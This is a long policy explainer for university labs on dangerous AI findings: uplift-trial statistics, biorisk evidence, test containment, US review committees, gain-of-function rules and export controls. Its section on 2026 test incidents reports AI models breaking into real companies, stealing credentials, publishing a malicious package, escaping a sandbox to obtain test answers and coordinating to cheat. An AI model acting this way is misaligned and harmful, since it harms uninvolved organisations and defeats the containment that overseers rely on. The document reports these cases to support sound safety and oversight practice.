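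The participants' experience helps explain the gap between these results and the models' high benchmark scores. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the cloning task, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that a text answer can't.

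### What 75 people per group can detect

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were far lower, which made the trial much less sensitive.

A rough calculation shows by how much. Let *p₁* be the success rate without AI, *p₂* the rate with it and *n* the number of people in each group. The smallest difference that a trial will detect 80% of the time, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, is approximately

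*p₂ − p₁* = (1.645 + 0.842) × √{[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / *n*}

The first number sets the false-alarm rate, and the second sets the chance of detection at 80%. With *p₁* at 6.6% and *n* at 75, *p₂* is about 20%. AI would therefore have to raise the number of people who succeed from five to 15 for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | Chance that 75 per group detects it | People per group for an 80% chance |
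|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | 18% | about 860 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 39% | about 250 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 79% | about 78 |
| 5 times | 33.0% | over 99% | about 25 |

These figures are approximate, and slightly optimistic when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated similar figures for the trial, with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

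A trial of this size would therefore miss a true doubling more often than it would detect one, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the model is safe. Whether a doubling matters depends on how many people try. If 1,000 people attempted the same tasks, a doubling would mean about 66 more successes.

The null result is still informative because its confidence interval excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety study might be designed to find. They recommend deciding in advance how much uplift would be tolerable, then testing whether the result falls below that limit, a method called equivalence testing. Hong and colleagues' main result would pass this test if the limit were a fivefold increase, but not if it were a twofold one. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a 95% chance of detecting the effect of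 concern, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with that probability would take about 440 people in each group.

The result also applies only to the models and conditions of the trial. The models date from mid-2025, the researchers supplied the materials and equipment, and participants had just four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A lab that finds a hazardous capability in a newer or more specialised model can't rely on this trial to dismiss it.

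There is no settled standard for such trials yet. In November 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* and is taking comments until 22 February.

### How strong is the evidence on biology?

Sceptics argue that much of the alarm about AI and biology rests on tests of planning, which is only an early stage of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Two compared chatbots with the internet and reported a statistical result, and neither found that chatbots helped significantly more. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" in a third but gave too few details to judge the result. The review found no study connecting better information to success at the later stages of an attack, and it cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have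 the skills and access to materials that those stages require.

Hong and colleagues' trial supports part of this argument. Participants worked in a laboratory, as the sceptics had asked, and the models did not help them complete more workflows, despite the models' impressive test scores.

The main reply is that the early studies were too small to be reassuring. If a study of 150 people can't reliably detect a doubling of the success rate when few succeed, a study of 45 can't either, unless success is common or the effect is very large. Some later results are also less reassuring. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. In August 2026, researchers reported synthesising and testing nearly 300 bacteriophage genomes generated by genomic language models,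 and 16 of the genomes worked.

Neither result shows that a novice could make a weapon. The first measured writing, and the second required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. But the sceptics' point about materials and skill is much weaker for a trained team that already has a laboratory than for novices. University labs mostly build tools for such teams, so they learn little about the risk from a null result with undergraduates. They learn more by testing whether a specialist can do more with their tool than with the best existing one.

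The evidence in computer security is more direct because a test network can closely resemble a real one. In 2026, several tests turned out to be connected to real networks.

### When the test does the damage

Anthropic's July investigation covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

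In the most serious case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then stole and used. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

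The models did all this without sophisticated hacking, using weak passwords, exposed pages and other well-known openings. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

The first search also missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion in January, which staff discovered in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A university lab that ran a few hundred tests could read all of its logs.

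A correctly configured test can fail too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave its agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found out when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In OpenAI's case, which prompted Anthropic's search, the environment was supposed to be sealed, but the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test.

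The OpenAI case shows the risk of restarting too soon. According to a timeline CSIS cites, models in training had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat weeks before the break-in. OpenAI discovered this after an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel. The US agencies accordingly list verifying and strengthening containment before resuming as a separate practice.

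Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside testers. Most of it is within a university's reach:

- Run the test in an isolated environment with no internet access, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Keep the keys for the model's interface outside that environment.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
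- Check that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible one tend to look for other routes.
- State limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), since a claim about the environment may be wrong.
- Monitor the run live, and end it if the model leaves its permitted scope.

The first item may be the hardest on a shared university cluster, where jobs often need the internet to download software. Using a separate machine with its network cable unplugged is crude but works for any model small enough to run on it.

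In biology and chemistry, the danger of testing a finding usually comes from what the test produces. Synthesising a predicted toxin to check the prediction could leave the lab with a real one. Even computational tests can produce something more dangerous than the original finding, such as a ranked list of the most promising designs or a version of the model fine-tuned to bring out its full ability.

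### When to stop testing

The incident guidance covers when to halt an out-of-control agent, but not when a lab has learned enough to stop testing. A workable rule, again an inference, is to stop when no plausible result of the next test would change what the lab does, or when the test would create something more dangerous than the lab already has.

To apply the rule, the lab writes down before each test which decision depends on the result and what the test will leave behind. Suppose a lab has shown that its model beats every public tool at predicting immune escape, and has already decided not to release the weights without outside review. Running the model on a dozen more viruses would not change that decision, and the lab would have a dozen more sets of predictions to protect. Comparing the model with a newly released public tool, on a virus already in the data, could change the decision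 and would add almost nothing to the hazard. The lab should run the comparison and skip the dozen viruses. The drug company's researchers stopped at a similar point in 2022.

A lab should end a test immediately, even if it could reveal more, after events such as a model acting outside its permitted scope, an unexplained network connection or a discovery that more people have access than the log lists. The UK institute's response is a reasonable model for what to do next. It paused its highest-risk tests and said that before restarting it would tighten internet controls, add live monitoring and redesign the tests. It resumed most of its work about two months later, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

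A lab that follows this rule will often stop testing while still unsure whether it has confirmed the finding. It should then assume the capability is real when deciding on access and release, as several AI companies did in 2025 when their tests couldn't rule out a danger. If settling the question matters enough, someone with better containment can finish the testing. For a hosted model, that may be the developer.

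## Which university committees can review it?

US universities that do biomedical research usually have two committees that could look at a dangerous finding, and federal policy requires many of them to set up a third by January 2027. An ethics board protects people who take part in studies, and a biosafety committee reviews experiments with genetic material. The new committee, called an institutional review entity (IRE), will review life-sciences research that could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. All three have authority over some research that uses AI. But if a finding consists only of a model and its outputs, with no human participants or laboratory work, federal rules don't clearly require any of them to review it.

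### Ethics boards

Ethics boards, known in the US as institutional review boards, get their authority from the Common Rule, a regulation that about 20 federal agencies apply to the research on people that they fund. A study needs review if the researchers collect information about living people by interacting with them, or use private information that could identify them. The board can reject the study, require changes, or suspend it.

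These are strong powers, but whether a study needs approval doesn't depend on its danger to the public. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) report in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* that boards at two universities approved their study, a two-day workshop where biosafety staff discussed a federal policy. A lab that trains a model on published virus sequences needs no such approval, because a virus sequence isn't information about a person.

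An uplift trial like Hong and colleagues' needs approval from an institutional review board because it recruits people. The board would ask whether participants could get hurt and whether they understood what they were agreeing to. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board can therefore approve a trial that is safe for its participants without considering whether the results would help an attacker.

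The restriction sensibly stops a board from blocking research because its members dislike the political implications. But it also means a lab can't cite ethics approval as evidence that someone has checked its model for misuse.

### Biosafety committees

Biosafety committees get their authority from the funding conditions of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH (2026) lists the current rules in a table of proposed changes. Universities with NIH support must follow its guidelines if they do research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules (DNA or RNA that has been recombined or made artificially). These universities must register a biosafety committee with NIH, and the committee reviews the experiments and the containment they need.

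Training a model on a genome doesn't trigger a review, because a data file contains no nucleic acid, but making one of the model's designs in the laboratory usually does.

NIH wants to widen the range of research that triggers review. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would cover natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins and prions. The policy would apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, including projects funded by others. However, the draft is limited to research "in laboratory settings", so an AI model would still fall outside it. NIH asked for comments on any "inadvertent gaps in oversight" until 19 October, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication.

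A lab should be careful about what it sends to a biosafety committee, even for an informal opinion. According to NIH's web page for institutions, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, universities must post the minutes of every committee meeting held since June 2025 on a public website. NIH may also release incident reports in full. A researcher who puts "model predicts immune-escape mutations in virus X" on the agenda may therefore make the finding public. It would be safer to speak to the biosafety officer first and keep sequences and prompts out of the paperwork.

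### What counts as dangerous gain-of-function research

The IRE comes from the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes biological agents more dangerous. The policy works through conditions on federal money, and according to its first footnote, stopping all such research in the US, including privately funded work, would take new legislation.

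Research counts as DGOF if it meets two conditions. It must be work with a biological agent, and it must aim for, produce or run a serious risk of producing at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's harmful consequences worse, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine
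- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing the hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as heavy agricultural losses or an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. This condition excludes a lot of harmless work. The definition of a biological agent covers microbes that can kill any kind of organism, including bacteriophages, which kill bacteria. A lab that helps a phage infect a new strain of bacteria has changed the phage's host range, which is on the list, but it probably hasn't endangered society.

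The seven outcomes closely resemble Pannu and colleagues' list of capabilities for biological models. A lab that has checked its model against that list has already done much of the work of deciding whether an experiment based on the model would count as DGOF.

A second category, "potential DGOF", covers research that could produce one of the outcomes and cause serious consequences. Experts in the field would have to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The government can fund potential DGOF research only after a federal review to make sure that it isn't actually DGOF.

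### Who reviews the research, and what happens if they are wrong

The principal investigator must first decide whether a proposal falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. If the investigator thinks it might, the IRE helps write an initial risk-benefit analysis before the proposal goes to a funding agency. If the agency is considering funding the proposal, the investigator and the IRE then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.

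An IRE must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to review potential DGOF research. Members cannot have conflicts of interest with the research they review. The U.S. Government encourages universities to add biosafety committee members and local residents, but doesn't require anyone who understands machine learning. An IRE could therefore meet every requirement and still be unable to judge how good a model's predictions are.

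The IRE is less independent than its membership rules suggest, because it writes the assessment with the investigator whose project it is assessing. It also has no explicit power to veto a project. If a project wins funding after federal review, the IRE checks at least once a year that the lab is following its plan, and can change the plan with the agency's approval.

A single federal body, the independent third-party review body, provides the stronger outside check. Its members must cover fields such as microbiology, biosecurity, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. It makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited review. It can also audit up to a quarter of investigators' attestations that their research is not DGOF. Without audits, an investigator who wrongly attests this might never face outside review.

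Investigators must also keep checking their research after it starts. If a project may have become DGOF research, the investigator must stop it immediately and notify the IRE, the university's designated DGOF contact and the federal funding agency within 24 hours. If it may have become only *potential* DGOF research, the investigator must still stop the project, complete an initial analysis with the IRE and inform the agency, but the policy sets no deadline for this.

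Investigators may find it hard to tell within a day which of these rules applies. Those who are unsure would be safer meeting the 24-hour deadline, because the penalties cover failing to recognise DGOF research as well as failing to report it. The government can revoke current federal funding and bar the investigator or university from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. It can also treat a researcher's violation as the university's own.

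New funding agreements must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. A careless "no" on the attestation form is therefore a legal risk for the university as well as a problem for the lab.

### Which deadlines have passed?

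The policy gave agencies and universities between 90 and 180 days to set up this system.

| Deadline | What is due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies establish the federal review body | No public announcement apparent |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to universities; officials establish a list of foreign "entities of concern" | No public announcement apparent |
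| 16 January 2027 | Universities establish IREs, name DGOF contacts and introduce annual training; agencies add the new terms to funding agreements | Not yet due |

The agencies may have met the first two deadlines despite the lack of an announcement. They could have formed the review body without publicising it, and the policy requires them to publish the list of entities only "as appropriate". One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, but another gives them 180, which would extend the deadline to January. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to the researchers it funds, uses the shorter period. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* likewise reported that implementation would come in mid-November.

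The delay matters to labs with projects already on hold. In its July notice, NIH said it would keep potential DGOF research paused until it had set its own requirements. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy dispute, this affects 40 projects paused in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

A lab that discovers a problem this month may be at a university with no IRE or DGOF contact, but it can still tell the funding agency and the university's research office within 24 hours. Its existing grant may not include the new penalties yet, but NIH already expects institutions to comply, so waiting until January would be unwise.

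It is unclear which universities need an IRE. One passage requires one at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with the potential for DGOF. Another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-sciences funding. A university that does only computational biology could be exempt under the first passage but covered by the second. Until an agency settles the question, a university with federal life-sciences funding should probably plan to have an IRE.

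### How the rules on computation changed

Before July 2026, US policy encouraged universities to review dangerous models. Section 6.2.2 of the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) encouraged oversight of in silico research (research done wholly by computation) that could produce dual-use models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen, or of a new biological agent or toxin. The reviewers would decide whether the research should be done and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly. This applied regardless of who funded the work.

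The section was voluntary, and universities faced no penalty for ignoring it. They also had little chance to use it, because the 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, the same month President Trump ordered its replacement.

The 2026 policy has no equivalent. It applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous biological agent as a result of computational research. But it does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if researchers use a model to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern. This exception covers research in countries the government lists, and research outside the US by listed institutions or individuals.

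| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purely computational work | Encouraged universities to review models that could directly enable dangerous designs | Does not prohibit it, unless an entity of concern is involved |
| Laboratory work based on a model's designs | Covered if it met the policy's definitions of risky research | Covered if it is DGOF or potential DGOF |
| Sharing the model's results and data | Part of the voluntary review | No specific provision for purely computational work |
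| New developments in AI and biology | Review of the whole policy at least every four years | The same, plus a federal monitoring group |

For purely computational work, the prohibition depends on who does the research and where, not on what the model can do. A US lab can use federal money to design an immune-escape variant on a computer without breaking the prohibition, but federal money cannot fund even a harmless protein model if a lab in a listed country builds it.

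There are good reasons not to prohibit computational research. A model can't infect anyone by itself, because someone still has to make what it designs. Most biological models pose no substantial risk, so a committee of five biologists might delay a lot of useful work without spotting the few dangerous ones. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes warnings from researchers who take a different view. They complain that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments, and say other parts of life science would not tolerate this.

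Both sides have a point, but the government could have left computational research legal and still encouraged universities to review the riskiest models, roughly as the 2024 section did. Universities can still review models now that the section has been removed, but a worried student or biosafety officer can no longer point to a current federal policy that recommends it.

Under the 2026 policy, the White House science office will convene a group of federal agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes this group as a new oversight body that will review how researchers use the technology. That seems to overstate its role, because the policy gives the group no power to review a project and no deadline for starting work. The policy also doesn't tell labs how to report a finding to the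 group.

### Three examples

Suppose a US university lab with NIH funding makes each of the following discoveries. The answers follow from the text of the rules, and agency guidance could change some of them.

| Discovery | Ethics board | Biosafety committee | IRE and federal review body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein-design model, with no laboratory work | Only if the study involves people or identifiable private data | No | No clear authority; the IRE could review it voluntarily |
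| The same model, followed by laboratory work | Same as above | Yes, if the lab uses recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA | Yes, if the work is DGOF or potential DGOF |
| A cyber-capable agent | Only if the study involves people or identifiable private data | No | No |

The lab trains a **protein-design model** on published sequences and finds that the model can predict which changes to an influenza surface protein would evade existing immunity. The finding resembles the second of the seven outcomes, and the policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics. The university therefore has to evaluate the project against the DGOF definition.

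The evaluation will probably end there, because DGOF is research "with a biological agent" and the lab has only sequences and a model. The separate rule for computational work suggests that the government didn't mean this phrase to cover studying a virus's sequence, though a cautious reader might argue that it does. Under this policy, the lab can publish its weights without asking the IRE, though export rules might still apply. The 24-hour deadline probably doesn't apply either. A short call to the DGOF contact would still be worthwhile, because the penalty for misreading the policy is severe.

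**The same model, followed by laboratory work.** The lab wants to test ten of the predicted variants. The biosafety committee becomes involved because the lab will use synthetic DNA. The IRE's involvement depends on what the lab plans to make. An isolated surface protein probably can't cause disease, so it may not be a biological agent. A live influenza virus carrying the same changes is clearly one, and making it to see whether it evades immunity could well be DGOF, which the government won't fund.

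The policy applies as soon as a proposal includes plans to make the virus, so the lab should seek review before it orders the DNA. If the federal body reviews the project and the lab wins funding, the plan for reducing risk can include strict cybersecurity and limits on sharing information. The IRE could use those provisions to protect the model's weights and predictions as well as the virus.

This gives labs an incentive to publish a model without testing its predictions. A lab that runs the tests may need approval from three bodies, while one that publishes the model and leaves the testing to others needs none, even though it gives the capability to many more people. Any federally funded US lab that then makes the virus has to follow the policy, but a private company or a foreign lab without US funding does not.

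**A cyber-capable agent.** The lab builds an agent that breaks into computers on a test network and copies itself, as the Toronto group did. The biosafety committee and the IRE have no authority because the work involves no biology. If the agent sends deceptive emails to real employees or collects identifiable records, the ethics board may have to review the study to protect those people, but it wouldn't decide whether the lab should release the agent's code.

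The university's information-security office can disconnect the test network, and the research office can ask the lab to delay publication. They have this authority because they run the university's systems and oversee its employees, but no federal policy sets out how they should assess the finding. The Toronto researchers consulted both kinds of office before publishing. A US lab in their position would also have to assemble its own review.

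### Committees with wider remits

Universities can also review research that involves no biological samples or human participants. Stanford University began doing this in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers applying for certain grants, initially from Stanford's AI institute, must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines discusses the statement with the researchers, who receive the money only after completing the process.

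The panel can consider all three examples above, because its remit covers harm to society from any field. In its first year, dual use was among the issues it raised most often, according to an evaluation published in 2021. All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 37% to 77%. A researcher's report that the review influenced them is also weaker evidence than a harm that the review prevented.

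The main weakness of Stanford's approach for unexpected discoveries is its timing. The panel reviews a project before it receives funding, but a lab may discover a hazardous capability two years later, when the panel has no grant to withhold. The panel could still help with a model like EVEScape, where the capability that causes concern is also the purpose of the research.

Germany has committees that researchers can consult during a project. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, and the national academy Leopoldina recommended that research institutions set up committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. The two organizations defined the most worrying research of this kind as work whose results other people could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The definition covers every discipline, so a German computer scientist whose AI agent can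 copy itself can go to the same committee as a virologist. A national joint committee supports the local ones.

The German committees mostly give advice, and researchers remain responsible for their own actions. This reflects Germany's constitutional protection of academic freedom and the two organisations' preference for self-regulation. A determined researcher can therefore ignore the committee unless the university or a funder acts on its advice. An advisory committee would still improve on the US position for two of the three examples, because the lab would at least know whom to ask.

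The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) covers fewer subjects but addresses a wider audience of governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and individual scientists. It gives them a shared approach to laboratory safety, laboratory security and dual-use research. It is not legally binding and does not set up a committee that a lab could send a finding to. A university could use it to justify reviewing a biological AI model from the design stage onwards, but not a cyber-capable agent, which is outside the life sciences.

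| Body | Can it review a purely computational finding? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Yes, if the project applies to a participating grant programme | Hold up the grant until researchers address the risks |
| German committees | Yes, in any field | Advise the researcher |
| WHO framework | Recommends oversight for the life sciences, but has no reviewers | Guide governments, institutions and researchers |

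### Can university staff apply these rules?

A committee with the right remit still needs staff who can tell which projects to send it. To test whether staff could do this under the 2024 US policy, Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to the University of Nevada, Reno, in October 2024, seven months before the policy was due to take effect. The participants spent two days discussing how they would apply it, in 16 small groups and two larger sessions. Gillum and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 words of transcripts.

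The participants supported the policy's aims but doubted that they could carry it out. They said that key terms were undefined and the text was hard to read, and worried that universities would interpret the same rule differently. One participant said that the people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". They complained that federal agencies had provided too little guidance and no money for the extra work, and asked for clearer definitions and practical examples.

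The workshop can't show how common these problems are. The researchers invited participants through professional networks, and participants who would have to do the extra work had a reason to emphasise its difficulty. They were also discussing a policy that nobody had yet put into practice. But the participants were among the people best placed to understand it, so their confusion is a bad sign for universities with less experience.

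Their complaints probably apply even more strongly to the 2026 policy. The older policy required review only for specified groups of agents and outcomes. The newer one relies on a judgement about risk instead of a list, which can catch a dangerous agent that nobody thought to list but gives staff less to check against. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters in an account carried by Huxiu that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The paused tuberculosis projects suggest that it could be too strict, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

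Clearer wording wouldn't solve every problem, because high-status investigators often resist safety requirements, according to earlier research cited by Gillum and colleagues. A biosafety officer who understands the policy may still struggle to stop a project led by a professor who brings in millions of dollars in grants. This is especially a problem for purely computational findings, where the officer has no federal rule to rely on.

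A lab can make a voluntary review easier by asking the committee a specific question, such as "Should we release weights that predict immune escape better than any public tool?" Reviewers then know what they have to decide and what expertise they need, whereas asking "Is this model dangerous?" tends to lead to a long argument about definitions. An IRE could invite a machine-learning researcher from outside the lab to help answer the specific question, under the same confidentiality agreement as its members. The university would also have to decide in advance whether the lab must follow the committee's answer, because the federal policy doesn't settle that.

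## Do export controls apply?

US export controls rarely apply to a finding that a university lab intends to publish in full. They can start to apply if the lab withholds part of it, even for safety, and the lab may then need a licence to explain the result to its own foreign students. Most withheld AI results wouldn't need a licence, because they aren't on a control list. The exceptions are mainly in biology, chemistry and computer intrusion, where labs also have the most reason to withhold.

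The rules most likely to matter are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, uses them to control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" in this sense means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a design or a protocol. A lab can work through the rules as five questions:

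1. Is the item subject to the regulations?
2. Has the lab published it, or does it intend to?
3. Is it on a control list?
4. Who will receive it?
5. What will they use it for?

### What the regulations cover

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every US-origin item elsewhere, apart from some listed exclusions. A lab's weights, code and notes are therefore subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies.

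Information that doesn't meet the EAR's definition of technology isn't subject to the EAR. A sentence reporting that a model outscored most virologists on a test is probably not covered, because it doesn't explain how to produce anything. The protocol that the model wrote during the test might be covered.

A lab may not need a licence to export an item that is subject to the EAR. If the item isn't on the control list, it has the label "EAR99", and the lab can send it to most people in most countries without a licence.

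The State Department controls weapons and the technical information directly related to them under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These cover nerve agents such as VX, so a US lab that repeated the 2022 drug-design experiment would have to check both sets of rules.

### Published work and fundamental research

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't cover published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR), information counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, so a lab that uploads its model weights for anyone to download has published them and doesn't need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first.

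Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors or reviewers, including those abroad, also counts as publication, as long as the sender intends the material to become public if the journal accepts it. If a US lab left controlled technology out of its paper but showed it to the reviewers, much as the drug-design researchers did with parts of their method, the rule wouldn't cover it, because the lab never meant to make it public. Sending that technology to a foreign reviewer could then require a licence.

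The rule has exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that are ready to use in making a gun. A gun file remains subject to the EAR even when anyone can download it. BIS has no such exception for AI models, but the gun rule is a precedent if the agency ever wants to control weights that are already public.

Before they publish, labs rely on the fundamental research exclusion in section 734.8 of the same part of the code, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It leaves research outside the regulations if the work is in science, engineering or mathematics, in a field where researchers ordinarily share their results, and is "intended to be published". While the exclusion applies, the lab can discuss unpublished results with foreign colleagues. A lab doesn't lose the exclusion just because journals reject its paper,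 according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

The exclusion originated in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. US officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting technology from American universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of US technology, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication. The directive made it US policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded university research, the government was to classify it, preferably deciding to do so before awarding the grant.

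The directive allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export-control law. A lab therefore can't rely on the directive alone to avoid a licence requirement and has to meet the terms of section 734.8.

Those terms don't cover everything a lab uses in its research. Controlled technology that a company shares under a confidentiality agreement stays controlled. UCOP, the University of California's central administration, warns its researchers that such agreements can create a need for a licence even in fundamental research. LBNL, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tells its staff that the exclusion applies only to technical data, so it doesn't cover a virus sample or a laboratory instrument. BIS tightened its controls on two kinds of biotechnology equipment in January 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review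 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A computational group that starts testing its designs in the laboratory may therefore have new rules to check.

### Which AI results are on a control list?

In biology, the Commerce Control List covers specific pathogens and toxins, some of their genetic material, and the technology for developing or producing them. Highly pathogenic avian influenza is on the list, but ordinary seasonal influenza isn't. A lab could therefore use the same model on both viruses and produce controlled technology only for the avian virus.

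It is harder to say whether a model's weights could count as technology for producing a listed virus. The regulations cover information "required" for developing or producing a listed item, and a model that works on every kind of protein is hard to describe that way. The description fits better for a model that a lab has fine-tuned on avian influenza and that reliably produces changes that help the virus spread. BIS doesn't appear to have publicly ruled on either case, so a lab with the second kind of model should ask its export-control office before sharing it privately.

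In computer security, the list covers software for generating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", and some of the technology for developing intrusion software itself. Intrusion software is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take data or change how a program runs. An AI agent that writes and launches its own attacks could be covered, depending on how it works. However, the technology control exempts disclosing vulnerabilities to people who can fix them, so a lab can normally send a software maintainer the details of a flaw.

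The list also briefly included model weights. In January 2025, BIS created Export Control Classification Number 4E091 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS described it as covering certain advanced "closed-weight" models, so it would not have applied to open-weight ones. It applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, far more than any university could afford.

BIS never enforced the rule. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The text stayed in the federal code for another 18 months. In May, a legal decision by Congress's watchdog, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), noted that the rule was still legally in effect even though Commerce was acting as if it were gone. BIS formally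 rescinded the rule on 19 November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the removed provisions included 4E091.

4E091, the entry for model weights, has been removed, though university web pages may still describe it as current law. No other entry covers weights as such, so most withheld models are probably EAR99. But a lab still has to check whether a particular model contains technology for something else on the Commerce Control List.

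### How a lab meeting can be an export

US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the release counts as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". US permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees, don't count as foreign nationals under this rule. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities among the typical users of deemed export licences.

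A release can happen without anyone handing over a file. *Deemed Export*, guidance from the SLAC national laboratory at Stanford, lists letting someone read a specification, explaining it aloud and giving hands-on training as forms of release.

Suppose a US lab has used its model to design a protocol for making highly pathogenic avian influenza spread more easily between mammals. Nobody has made the virus, and the lab has decided not to publish the protocol. At the weekly meeting, a student shows it on the screen. BIS requires a licence to export this kind of technology to most countries outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items.

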